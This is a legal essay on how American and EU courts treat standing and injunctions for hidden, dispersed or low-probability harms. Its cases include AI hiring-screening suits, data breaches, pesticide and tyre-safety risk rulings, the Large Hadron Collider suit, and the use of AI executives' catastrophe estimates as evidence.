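The plaintiffs' choice of defendant also mattered. Vargas sued the platform, so one withheld advertisement from any of its housing advertisers would be enough, whereas Opiotennione had to connect herself to four particular companies. *Vargas* is an unpublished ruling that does not bind later judges, while *Opiotennione* is binding in the Fourth Circuit. Rushing's point about the public websites is fair, but her opinion also describes a Facebook button that explains why a user is seeing an advertisement, and only people who received the advertisement can press it.

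### Testing the software from outside

Vargas and her friend had in effect run the kind of test that the Supreme Court accepted in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982). In that case, a Black tester and a white tester asked the same Virginia landlord about apartments, and his employees told the Black tester that there were none and the white tester that there were some. The justices let the Black tester sue over the lie under the Fair Housing Act, but not the white tester, who had heard the truth.

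*TransUnion* seems to cast doubt on the Court's 1982 statement in *Havens* that an injury may exist solely because a statute creates a right. The core of *Havens* is safer, since the landlord's employees lied to a real person. A tester who sends hiring software an application from an invented person is less clearly injured when the software gives it a low score.

Discrimination by software is also harder to detect. A few test visits can expose a landlord who turns away every Black caller. But suppose a program rejects 30% of older applicants and 25% of equally qualified younger ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, testers would need to send about 1,250 applications from each group. The company might well notice 2,500 similar applications and block them.

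Trade secrecy limits what the test results can prove. Testers can show that older applicants did worse, but the company can reply that something else in the applications explains the difference, and the testers cannot examine the model to check. Unlike a claim of state secrets, a claim of trade secrecy rarely keeps evidence out of a lawsuit. A judge can order the company to show the model to the other side's lawyers and experts and forbid them to pass anything on. Secrecy therefore hurts plaintiffs most before that point, when a person is deciding whether to sue or when a judge is deciding, as in *Opiotennione*, whether she has alleged enough to continue. An order that protects a secret from competitors also keeps the evidence from other people whom the same software rejected.

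### Fifteen thousand applicants and one software company

Derek Mobley, who is Black, disabled and over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that its screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). Mobley had reason to suspect a common cause because he was rejected so many times. Most people screened by the same software apply for fewer jobs and have no such reason, since an applicant can infer very little from one rejection.

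A group action can reach people who never learned of the decision. In May 2025 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, provisionally allowed Mobley's age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action. Other applicants could then be notified and choose to join, and more than 15,000 have. An ordinary class action usually covers more people, because it includes everyone who fits the description unless they opt out, even those who never heard of the case. Mobley's lawyers now want classes like this for race, sex, age and disability.

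Workday failed to have the discrimination claims dismissed in June 2026, according to Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). On 10 November it asked Judge Lin to refuse to certify the classes and to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. Workday calls itself a vendor that made none of the hiring decisions. It says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on. More than 11,500 organisations use its software. Lin has scheduled a hearing on the classes for March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

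Workday's argument about the features has some force, because showing that one feature disadvantages older people would prove little about the others. Its other argument shows how hard it is to sue over a decision the applicant can't see. To belong to the collective, an applicant must show that the tools "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" her, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. An applicant can't tell from a rejection email whether the employer had a feature switched on at the time, and only Workday or the employer could have a record of it.

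Under *TransUnion*, every class member needs standing to collect damages, although the justices left open whether she must show it before a judge certifies the class. If the applicants win, the next dispute may well be over which of them resemble the 1,853 and which resemble the 6,332. Trade secrecy matters less for a list of the people whom the software scored than it does in testing, since the list is not a formula. It matters more for the settings that each employer chose and for how the features rank people. Both sides' experts would have to examine these to say whether 15,000 people have one complaint or thousands of different ones.

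### When thieves copy the records

People usually get a letter when hackers steal their data. In the spring of 2022, hackers took nearly three million driver's licence numbers from the insurer Elephant, apparently by typing other people's names and addresses into its online quote form, which filled in the licence numbers automatically. Elephant wrote to everyone affected and offered a year of free credit monitoring, and four of them sued.

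In the Fourth Circuit's *Christopher Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company* (2025), Judge Julius Richardson let only two of the plaintiffs continue. Jaime Cardenas and Christopher Holmes had found their driver's licence numbers listed on the dark web, an anonymous part of the internet where criminals trade stolen data. Richardson compared this to the old legal wrong of publicising private information, and held that people are injured when information they have good reason to guard becomes accessible to many others. Trinity Bias and Robert Shaw could show only that the hackers had their numbers, and he regarded disclosure to a few people as a different kind of harm.

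Richardson's approach helps people who sue over data, because he compared harms rather than the technical elements of the old claim. It did not matter that Elephant had published nothing and was itself a victim of the hackers. Richardson also disagreed with the 2023 appeals ruling against people whose licence numbers a company had disclosed, because he did not think information had to be embarrassing to count as private.

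Richardson was much stricter about future harm. The four plaintiffs also wanted an order making Elephant improve its security, and said they faced a risk of identity theft. The same court held in 2017 that a 33% chance of identity theft is not a substantial risk. If each of the three million people had a 30% chance of being impersonated, about 900,000 could expect to become victims, yet none could show an imminent injury. Other appeals courts have accepted the risk after thefts of credit card numbers, Social Security numbers and pharmacy records. Richardson thought those courts had not worked through the steps a thief would have to take, which are to buy a particular person's licence number, combine it with other details, and use it before the person renewed the licence. Following *Clapper*, he also refused to count Bias and Shaw's anxiety or the hours they had spent checking their accounts.

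The two pairs of plaintiffs differed in what they had been able to discover. Someone whose number is for sale, but who has not looked for it or does not know how, can show no more than Bias and Shaw could, though she may benefit if a judge lets Cardenas and Holmes represent a class. Companies also have good reasons not to describe their security in public. Elephant had not confirmed how the hackers got in, so the plaintiffs had to guess. They lost their request for better security partly because they could not explain why another theft was likely.

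### Fear and disclosure in European law

The European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018, lets people claim compensation for non-financial harm. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency that put millions of people's personal data online. The judges held that fear of misuse can itself be damage if a national judge finds the fear well founded, and that the agency had to prove its security was adequate. Bias and Shaw would have had a much better chance under that rule.

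It has limits, some of which resemble the American ones. In January 2024 the same judges considered a case in which staff at a German electronics shop gave one customer's papers to another and got them back within half an hour, apparently unread. The judges held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not enough, much as Kavanaugh reasoned about the letter in the drawer. A more basic limit is that people can't fear the misuse of data they don't know has leaked.

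The right to find out matters more than compensation. In the EU, organisations must tell people about leaks that put them at high risk, and anyone may ask what data an organisation holds about them and how an automated decision used it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice applied this right to an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The firm that made the assessment claimed trade secrecy. The court held that the firm did not have to hand over its algorithm, but that the customer was entitled to an explanation an ordinary person could understand. A firm claiming trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or judge, who weighs the firm's interest against the customer's. In the United States, an applicant who suspects a hidden score generally has to get a lawsuit past the first stage before a judge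 will weigh these interests.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes a similar approach to defective products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the judge to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the judge must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, the judge must also presume whichever of these the claimant has shown to be likely. Manufacturers may rebut these presumptions.

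These rules address the difficulty that defeated Opiotennione, who needed facts that only the other side had. They would not have helped her, because the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not a missed apartment or a refused job. The European Commission had proposed a companion law that would have eased the burden of proof in other claims over AI, including discrimination in recruitment, but abandoned it in 2025. A European farmer whom a lender ranked at the bottom would have to rely on data protection law, which would at least let him ask the lender whether software had ranked him.

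## Small probabilities of large harm

A person whom a product exposes to a tiny chance of death cannot point to a harm she has suffered, even if the manufacturer publishes all its data, because she has not been hurt yet and probably never will be. In American federal courts, her right to sue depends on whether the increased risk itself counts as an injury. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal agencies, has answered this question in several ways.

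Suppose a federal health agency approves an AI system that checks prescriptions, and pharmacies use it for ten million patients. It misses dangerous drug combinations slightly more often than the older software did, which raises each patient's lifetime risk of a fatal reaction by 1 in 200,000. On average, this would kill 50 patients, and the chance that it kills nobody is less than one in a billion billion. Yet each patient has a 99.9995% chance of not being killed by the change, and nobody can tell in advance who will die.

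### Two to four cancers among half a million members

The figure of 1 in 200,000 comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide gas that thins the ozone layer and so lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Under a treaty, developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for uses that the treaty's members agreed were critical. The EPA allowed 16.8 million pounds for that year. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, thought this was too much, partly because large stocks were left over. Its expert estimated that the exemption would cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

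The judges first dismissed the case for lack of standing. Using the annual risk, they calculated that even if the group's members were immortal, about 12,000 years would pass before the rule killed one of them. The EPA's own expert then told them that it was more suitable to measure the risk over a lifetime. The rule would give a person a lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer of 1 in 200,000 by the industry's estimate and 1 in 129,000 by the EPA's. Among nearly half a million members, that came to between two and four cancers, and the judges decided that the group had standing. The group still lost, because the judges held that the treaty members' later agreements about exemptions were not law that an American court could enforce.

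Judge Raymond Randolph, who wrote the opinion, declined to say whether courts should use numbers to decide such cases, or whether any measurable increase in the risk of serious illness would be enough. He mentioned both the risk to an individual and the number of members who would fall ill, without saying which had persuaded him. The difference matters to a patient suing alone, and to an association of 5,000 people, among whom only one-fortieth of a death would be expected.

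### Why a risk is not the injury

A year later Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the same court, tried to limit the ruling in a case about tyre-pressure warnings. After Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres in 2000, Congress told regulators to require new cars to have a dashboard warning for significantly under-inflated tyres. Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, said the resulting rule was too weak and that a stricter one would prevent crashes that would hurt several hundred Americans a year.

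In the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), Kavanaugh agreed that a crash is a concrete injury and particular to the person in it, however many people crash. But he doubted that the injury was imminent, because nobody could say which of 300 million people would be hurt, or when. Counting the increased risk itself as the injury would have solved this problem, since Public Citizen's members already bore the risk. Kavanaugh rejected that approach because he thought that a risk is abstract and that everybody bears it equally. He also noted that the Supreme Court distinguishes between harms that have happened, harms that are imminent and harms that might happen some day, and that this distinction would disappear if a plaintiff could redescribe any possible harm as a present risk.

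The claim about the same dose is the weakest of these, because someone who drives 30,000 miles a year bears far more of the risk than someone who drives only to church on Sundays. The point about redescription is much harder to answer, because every future harm, however unlikely, comes with a risk that exists today.

Kavanaugh also thought adding the members' claims together would not help, since each of the 130,000 claims would still be remote. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier ruling, in which Randolph had counted the cancers he expected among half a million people. Kavanaugh wrote that he would have dismissed the case at once if he had only the Supreme Court's decisions to follow. Because his own court had accepted some claims about risk, he set a two-part test. A plaintiff must show that the government's action substantially increases the risk of harm and that the resulting risk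 is substantial. He gave no numbers for either part, but he called for both to be read very strictly.

Four tyre makers had also challenged the rule, arguing that a weak standard for cars would lead to more crashes and that the victims would sue them. Kavanaugh found this too speculative, so the companies' interest in avoiding lawsuits was no better a basis for suing than their customers' interest in avoiding crashes.

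### A trial about statistics before the trial

Kavanaugh's court gave Public Citizen two weeks to produce evidence of the risk. The group's statistician estimated that the rule raised a member's lifetime risk of death by between 1.2 and 8.3 in 100,000, which implied between one and eleven deaths among the 130,000 members. Even the low figure was more than twice the 1 in 200,000 risk of a treatable cancer that had been enough for NRDC.

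In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008), the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because the judges thought the estimate of the risk was unreliable. They did not say that a risk of this size was too small. The data included recalled tyres, which usually fail because of a defect rather than low pressure. The statistician had also counted the 58% of cars in which Public Citizen's preferred trigger would give an earlier warning, but ignored the 39% in which it would give a later one. When he estimated the harm from another feature, a delay of up to 20 minutes before the warning light came on, he overlooked the longer trips that people with short commutes also make.

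Judge David Sentelle agreed with the result but thought this kind of discussion belonged in congressional committees and agencies. If judges kept considering probabilistic harm, he thought, they would find themselves "looking more and more like legislatures rather than courts". He had a point about the procedure, because the judges examined most of the evidence they would have needed to decide whether the rule was reasonable in the course of deciding that they could not consider that question.

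In *Food & Water Watch v. Vilsack* (2015), the D.C. Circuit applied the same test to chicken inspection. The Agriculture Department had taken many federal inspectors off the slaughter line, left more of the sorting to company staff, and assigned more inspectors to check procedures and test for bacteria elsewhere in the plant. Inspectors swore that they used to look at 30 birds a minute each, and that one inspector faced up to 200 a minute under a pilot version. Two consumers and an advocacy group said that the changes would make people ill.

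The judges called the inspectors' statements possibly "alarming" but held that the plaintiffs had described only part of the scheme, without addressing how the extra checks would affect the chicken as a whole. The plaintiffs' best figure was that, under some scenarios, the new system would cause 0.1% of the illnesses from Campylobacter, a common bacterium in poultry. The department attributed 169,005 such illnesses a year to poultry, so 0.1% would be about 170 extra cases a year, or a lifetime risk of roughly 1 in 24,000 for an average American. That is far higher than the risk of skin cancer in the methyl bromide case. But the department's study found that illnesses would stay the same or fall under most scenarios. The plaintiffs themselves had called the change "ambiguous", and the judges replied that "An ambiguous increase in risk is hardly a substantial increase in risk."

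Other appeals courts have accepted such claims more readily. In 2003 the Second Circuit, which covers New York and two neighbouring states, let a consumer challenge the Agriculture Department's failure to ban meat from cattle that might have had mad cow disease. It accepted that a greater risk of disease can be an injury in suits over food. The poultry plaintiffs asked the D.C. Circuit for the same treatment, but the court said it did not need to decide whether that ruling was right, because they had not shown an increase in risk.

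### Seven hundred thousand members and no name

The Supreme Court considered unnamed victims in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009). The Forest Service had stopped giving notice and taking public comments before small sales of fire-damaged timber. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with three others, would have asked whether there was a realistic threat that the practice would, in the reasonably near future, harm some members of the groups that sued. He thought the threat was obvious, since one can know that snow will fall in New England this winter without knowing in which towns.

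Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, replied that this test would "make a mockery of our prior cases", according to the ABA Journal's *Scalia Rejects Standing Based on Affidavit of Frequent Forest Visitor*. Courthouse News quotes his account of the argument, in which some unidentified members of the 700,000-strong Sierra Club would visit some unidentified parcels of forest and suffer some unidentified harm. He required the groups to name a member unless the practice affects every member, since there is then no doubt about who is affected.

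Taken together, these rulings give different answers for the ten million patients.

| Approach | What the judge looks for | Can the patients sue? |
|---|---|---|
| NRDC (2006) | A measurable lifetime risk, and some expected victims | A large association probably can |
| Public Citizen (2007) | A substantial increase that leaves a substantial risk | Probably not |
| *Food & Water Watch* (2015) | The effect of the whole system compared with the old one | Only if the system is more dangerous overall |
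| *Summers*, majority | A named member who will be harmed | Not if the injury is death; perhaps if it is exposure |
| *Summers*, dissent | A realistic threat to some member | A large association can |

The patients would have trouble with the Public Citizen test whether their existing risk was high or low. If one patient in 1,000 would have died of a drug reaction anyway, the new system raises the risk by only half of one per cent, which is hardly a substantial increase. If only one in a million would have died anyway, the new system makes the risk six times as high, but that is still about 1 in 167,000, which a strict judge may not call a substantial probability.

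Courts also have to choose what to compare the system with. Suppose it saves 60 lives by catching dosing errors that the old software missed, but its other mistakes cause 50 deaths. If a court compares it with the old software, as in the poultry case, the system makes patients safer and nobody has standing, including the 50. But in the tyre case, the judges compared the rule with the stricter version that Public Citizen said the law required. If a court likewise compares the system with a corrected version, every patient bears an extra risk of 1 in 200,000. That comparison would be much better for the patients, but they would need a statute that arguably required the correction.

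Bradley and Young's approach in *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* relies on the lawmaker's judgment rather than a numerical threshold, so standing would depend entirely on the law under which the agency approved the system.

Kavanaugh suggested that the victims could wait, since state law lets people sue over a crash once it has happened. Waiting works badly for the patients, because a family usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the death. If 10,000 of the ten million patients would have died of drug reactions anyway, the new system caused 50 of the 10,050 deaths, so the chance that it caused any particular one is about 0.5 per cent. Unless the records show what went wrong in a particular case, all 10,050 families would lose. If only ten patients would have died anyway, the system caused 50 of the 60 deaths, and every family would have a good case. A company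 is therefore least likely to lose such suits when its product adds to a danger that is already common.

### A catastrophe that kills everyone or no one

Now suppose the prescription system causes no scattered deaths, but has a 1 in 200,000 chance of failing in a way that kills all ten million patients at once. The average number of deaths is still 50 and each patient's risk is the same, but by far the most likely result is that nobody dies. Randolph's reasoning about two to four members no longer works, because an association would lose either none of its members or all of them. Scalia's objection no longer applies either, since every patient can be named as a victim in advance. A court would still have to decide whether the harm is imminent.

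The scale of a disaster helps less with that question than one might expect, because standing depends on the plaintiff's own injury, which is the same whether a patient dies alone or with ten million others. A 1996 D.C. Circuit opinion on the risk of forest fires said that the more drastic an injury is, the smaller the increase in its probability has to be. This lets a judge accept a smaller increase in risk for death than for a rash, but it doesn't obviously let her accept an even smaller one because ten million other people would also die. Kavanaugh relied on that opinion for his two-part test without adopting the sliding scale.

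Opponents of nuclear power got around the problem in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). At the time, an Act of Congress limited the total that victims of a nuclear accident could recover to $560 million. An environmental group, a labour union and people who lived near two plants under construction in the Carolinas argued that this limit was unconstitutional. But it would matter only after an accident, and a federal study had put the chance of a catastrophic one at about one in a million per reactor per year. *Accidents and Bookies*, a comment on the trial judge's ruling, cites that figure as the reason the suit seemed so hard to bring.

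The plaintiffs relied on harms that the nuclear plants would cause even without an accident, since normal operation would warm nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation. The trial judge found a "substantial likelihood" that the company could not finish the plants without the limit on liability for accidents, which linked the limit to those harms. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that this gave the plaintiffs standing, and did not require the injury to be related to their reason for suing. It then upheld the Act that set the limit.

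Justice John Paul Stevens thought this chain of events was too delicate to support a lawsuit, and that the majority was giving the country legal advice. "We are not statesmen; we are judges," he wrote. The comment *Judges as Statesmen* (1978) described the Court as jumping the hurdles of standing to uphold the Act. The justices do seem to have wanted to settle a question that was holding up the industry, but the Court has not overruled the decision.

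A similar argument might work for AI if Congress limited developers' liability for a catastrophe. People living beside a new data centre who breathe exhaust from its gas turbines have an ordinary injury. They could challenge the limit if they proved that nobody would finance the data centre without it. They would need evidence like that in *Duke Power*, where the industry had told Congress that it would not build plants without protection. The approach is no use against the development of a dangerous model, because it works only if striking down a government measure would stop the exhaust.

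### The suit against the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, asked a federal judge in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator on the French-Swiss border. They said the collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, a particle called a strangelet that would convert the planet into more of itself, or a magnetic monopole that would set off another runaway reaction. CERN, the European organisation that runs the collider, had published a safety review that found no basis for concern. The physicists Sheldon Glashow, Frank Wilczek and Richard Wilson filed an amicus brief.

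Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that she had no jurisdiction over the Large Hadron Collider lawsuit, so she did not decide who was right. The plaintiffs relied on the same environmental impact statute as the students in *SCRAP*, and it covers only major federal actions. Gillmor held that U.S. involvement in the collider did not qualify. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the United States had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and helped build 38 of about 1,890 magnets. It could send an observer to CERN's council but had no vote. The collider had already broken down by the time she ruled, according to Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*.

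The Ninth Circuit rejected the appeal for different reasons in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). The judges held that Wagner needed a credible threat of harm but had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences". Even with a credible threat, he could not trace "the alleged injury, destruction of the earth" to the American government's failure to write a report. An order against the government would not have stopped CERN, which Wagner had never properly served with the lawsuit. The judges did not object that everyone else on the planet faced the same alleged harm.

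So no judge had to compare Wagner's fears with the physicists' assurances. In "The Black Hole Case" (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson considered how one might have done so. A judge cannot check the physics, and nearly everyone who can belongs to a profession that wants the experiment to go ahead. Johnson argued that a judge can still examine how the experts reached their estimate, by asking whether the theory behind it is likely to change, whether the work may contain mistakes, whether the scientists were too ready to believe a reassuring answer, and whether their money and careers depended on it. This is closer to judges' ordinary work, since they often assess witnesses whose subjects they don't understand.

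The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues used arithmetic to make a related point about the collider. If *A* stands for the safety argument being sound, the chance of disaster is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(disaster | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its reasoning is flawed, in which case the risk would be one in 10,000. The total risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. But the one in 10,000 is a guess, and a plaintiff could get almost any total by changing it. I think Johnson's questions would help a judge who already had a case before her, but they would not have given Wagner standing. Every profession has an interest in its own work, so doubts about the experts can't by themselves make a threat credible.

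### When the defendant supplies the estimate

Wagner had to argue against the people who built the machine, whereas critics of AI can quote AI developers' own warnings. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, has put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10% to 20%. Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public statement in 2023 that treated extinction from AI as a risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war.

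If a judge accepted an estimate such as a 10% chance that everyone dies, the size of the risk would no longer be the problem. Each person would have a 10% chance of dying, which is 20,000 times the risk of skin cancer in the methyl bromide case. A company would also struggle to argue that the threat was not credible if its chief executive had described it in public, and American evidence rules generally let plaintiffs use an opponent's own statements against it.

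Most of the other requirements would still be hard to meet. The executives estimated the danger from AI in general, but a plaintiff needs to show how much one company or one agency decision adds to it. If nine other developers would carry on, an order against the tenth might change the risk very little. The plaintiff could reply, as in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, that a partial reduction is enough, but she would have to show some reduction. Anthropic says it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. If that is right, stopping Anthropic alone could raise the risk, and a judge who followed the poultry ruling might call the net effect ambiguous. The estimates also lack dates, and many of the feared disasters require a criminal or a government to misuse a model, so the plaintiff would be relying on the kind of long chain of events that defeated the plaintiffs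 in *Clapper*.

The source of the numbers also matters. Judges rejected Public Citizen's sworn statistical analysis because it included the wrong tyres, and a figure that somebody gave in an interview has no data to examine. Johnson's questions about influence are also harder to answer here than for the collider. An executive who warns of catastrophe may be admitting something against the company's interest, advertising how powerful its products are, or seeking rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

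The estimates would therefore help a plaintiff most at the start of a case, when she only has to make plausible allegations, and less once she needed evidence. Public Citizen, which could not prove its numbers about tyres, is one of several nonprofits that sued AI developers under California law in November 2026, citing company leaders' warnings.

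## Whose harm counts when a court decides on an injunction

Before a federal judge orders a company or an agency to stop what it is doing, she has to consider the public interest. The public includes patients, passengers and neighbours whose own risk is too small to give them standing to sue. How much weight their harm gets depends on where it comes up in the injunction test, who the defendant is, and whether the order would reach them.

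### Where outsiders enter the test

In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), after a jury found that the auction site had infringed another company's patent, the Supreme Court set out when a winning plaintiff may have a permanent injunction, the kind issued after a final decision. The plaintiff must show that it has suffered irreparable harm, that money would not make up for it, that the balance of hardships between the two sides favours an order, and that the order would not damage the public interest. The first three requirements concern the two sides, and only the last covers people outside the case.

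The Court applied this test in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), which Justice Breyer later cited in his *Clapper* dissent. A trial judge had stopped nearly all planting of Monsanto's genetically engineered alfalfa, and had barred the Agriculture Department from allowing even limited planting, until the department finished an environmental impact statement. The Court held that the farmers could sue but lifted both orders. Justice Alito reasoned that the department might allow planting only far from the farmers' fields, where it would not harm them. Other growers might still be at risk, but the farmers could not rely on that harm because they had not brought a class action.

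Some courts consider harm to people outside the case slightly earlier. The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, words its third factor as the risk that an injunction "will harm others", according to an opinion on FindLaw. This covers only people the order would hurt, so the court considers those it would protect later, under the public interest factor.

### Whales and submarines

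The sonar case, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), involved uncertain harm on both sides. The Navy planned 14 exercises off southern California between February 2007 and January 2009 to practise finding submarines. Diesel-electric submarines are almost silent, so crews send out pulses of sound and listen for the echo. At least 37 species of marine mammals live in the same waters. The law requires a full environmental impact statement for projects with significant effects. The Navy prepared a shorter assessment, concluded that the effects would not be significant, and started training the same day. The Natural Resources Defense Council, which also brought the methyl bromide case, sued.

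The assessment had nevertheless predicted 564 physical injuries to marine mammals and about 170,000 disturbances, such as interrupted feeding or migration. The justices disagreed about how to read the injury figure. The Navy's model predicted eight injuries a year, all to common dolphins, and 274 temporary disturbances a year to beaked whales. The Navy counted those disturbances as injuries because beaked whales are sensitive to sonar and hard to study, which brought the two-year total to 564. It also stressed that nobody had documented a sonar injury in those waters in 40 years. The plaintiffs replied that beaked whales dive so deep and surface so briefly that the Navy might not notice if it hurt one.

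The trial judge first banned the sonar. After an appeals court told her to find a compromise, she allowed it under six conditions, and the Navy contested two of them. One required crews to switch off the sonar whenever they saw a marine mammal within 2,200 yards, compared with the Navy's limit of 200. The other required them to cut its power by 75% when layers of water at different temperatures made it easier for a submarine to hide.

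Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, held that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible. This rule did not change the result, because the trial judge had found harm nearly certain, and Roberts held that the Navy would win even if the plaintiffs had proved irreparable harm.

Roberts thought the worst that could happen to the plaintiffs, who watched, studied and photographed marine mammals, was harm to "an unknown number" of the animals. If the injunction's conditions made training unrealistic, however, the Navy would send a poorly trained force to sea and endanger the fleet. Senior officers had sworn that an exercise can take days to develop, so one shutdown could waste several days of training. The appeals judges had called the Navy's fears speculative because it had never trained under the conditions. Roberts answered that the same is almost always true when an order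 would change what a defendant does, and that the judges should have deferred to the officers.

He had a point about predictions, but it applies equally to the harm that an order would prevent, and he gave the officers' forecasts about training more weight than the Navy's own cautious forecast about beaked whales. He also counted the public on one side only. National defence entered the balance as a public interest, while the whales entered it as the plaintiffs' research and recreation, even though Congress had protected marine mammals for everybody's benefit. (The same statute let the Defense Department exempt activities necessary for national defence, and it had exempted these.)

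Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting with Justice David Souter, relied on the higher figures. Of the 564 injuries, 436 were to Cuvier's beaked whales, and as few as 1,121 of these whales may live off the west coast. She would have used a sliding scale, in which a plaintiff who is very likely to win needs less proof of harm. She accepted that the training served critical interests, but thought the Navy should have asked Congress for an exemption instead of breaking the law. Roberts objected that she barely mentioned the Navy's interests, and she did give them only a couple of sentences. Her better argument was that the Navy's full impact statement, due in January 2009, a month after the last exercise, would come too late to influence any of them. Roberts replied that a judge could order the Navy to write the statement without also restricting its sonar.

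Breyer agreed that the two conditions should go, because the trial judge had never explained why she rejected the officers' evidence. He also noted that nobody had estimated how much harm would remain once the Navy followed the four conditions it accepted. Without that figure, a judge cannot tell what the other two would achieve. He would have kept the appeals court's milder version of them, under which the Navy had already been training for months. His approach compares the benefit of each restriction with its burden, which suits scattered harms better than asking whether whales matter more than the fleet.

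### How lower courts read the public interest

Roberts did not explain how judges in other cases should identify the public interest. In *The Preliminary Injunction Standard*, M Devon Moore (2019) surveyed how federal judges interpreted it over the following decade and found little agreement. The Fourth Circuit required plaintiffs to prove all four factors. The Third Circuit required them to prove likely success and irreparable harm, then weighed all four factors together. Several other appeals courts let a strong showing on one factor make up for a weak showing on another. Moore thinks the courts differ partly because judges hesitate to give much weight to a factor they cannot define.

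Judges also disagree about whether an injunction must help the public or only avoid harming it. In a 2015 case, a buyer wanted to stop the owners of minor league baseball teams from selling them to someone else. The judge found that no public interest was at stake, counted that in the buyer's favour, and granted the injunction. A judge who required a benefit to the public could have refused it.

Moore says the weight of the public interest factor depends on the parties and outsiders whom the order would directly affect, the law behind the claim, and the breadth of the order. In a 1985 dispute over the price of natural gas, an electricity company in Mississippi sued its supplier. Although the dispute looked private, the appeals court counted the thousands of households that would have paid the overcharge through their bills. Moore adds in a footnote that a clear threat to public safety bears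 on the public interest whoever the parties are, which would let a judge consider dispersed harm in an ordinary commercial case.

The study describes the confusion well but does not count outcomes, so it does not show how often the public interest changes a result. Moore also warns that judges make the public interest factor empty if they reason that the public always benefits when people obey the law, because that only repeats their view of who is likely to win.

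### When the government is the opponent

The outsiders' position changes when the defendant is the government, because it claims to represent them. Jean Marc Nken said that he had suffered persecution in Cameroon for joining protests, and asked an appeals court to delay his deportation while it considered his case. Roberts wrote in *Nken v. Holder* (2009), which FindLaw reproduces, that judges should decide on such stays with four factors much like those in *Winter*. He added that the last two factors, which cover harm to the other side and to the public, "merge when the Government is the opposing party". (A federal appeals court had to apply the same four factors in April 2026, in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War.)

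Roberts held that the public always has an interest in the prompt execution of deportation orders, and that each delay prolongs a breach of the law. He rejected the reasoning of some lower courts that the public loses nothing if one more person stays in the country for a few months, though he recognized that the public also has an interest in preventing wrongful deportations. A harm that is tiny for any one American therefore counted, because the government was there to assert it.

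In *Nken*, Roberts held that deportation is not in itself an irreparable harm, partly because people who later win their cases can return with their old immigration status, a point for which he cited the government's brief. According to the encyclopedia article *Nken v. Holder*, the government admitted to the Supreme Court in 2012 that its brief had been inaccurate and had overstated how reliably it brought people back.

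Merging the two factors can help or hurt people who face a dispersed risk. Suppose the health agency withdrew its approval of the prescription system that would kill 50 of ten million patients, and the company asked a judge to restore the approval. The 50 deaths would be part of the government's own case. If a group of patients challenged the approval instead, the agency would represent the public against them, and they would have to prove that the agency was wrong about what the public needs.

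Moore calls the merger imprecise, since a government does not always speak for the public, least of all for minorities. If courts presume that it does, the "house always wins". In 2016, for example, the Fifth Circuit put the State Department's interest in national defence ahead of a nonprofit's claim that the Constitution protected its right to publish designs for weapons. But judges sometimes reject the presumption. Many hold that the public has no interest in the enforcement of an unconstitutional law, and in a 1983 case about disability benefits the Ninth Circuit said it would make its own judgment about the public interest.

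When two governments oppose each other, some judges treat their public interests as cancelling out. The Seventh Circuit did so in 2011, when Great Lakes states wanted federal agencies to do more to keep invasive carp out of the lakes. Moore objects that the people on each side are unlikely to have equal amounts at stake.

### Orders that protect only the plaintiff

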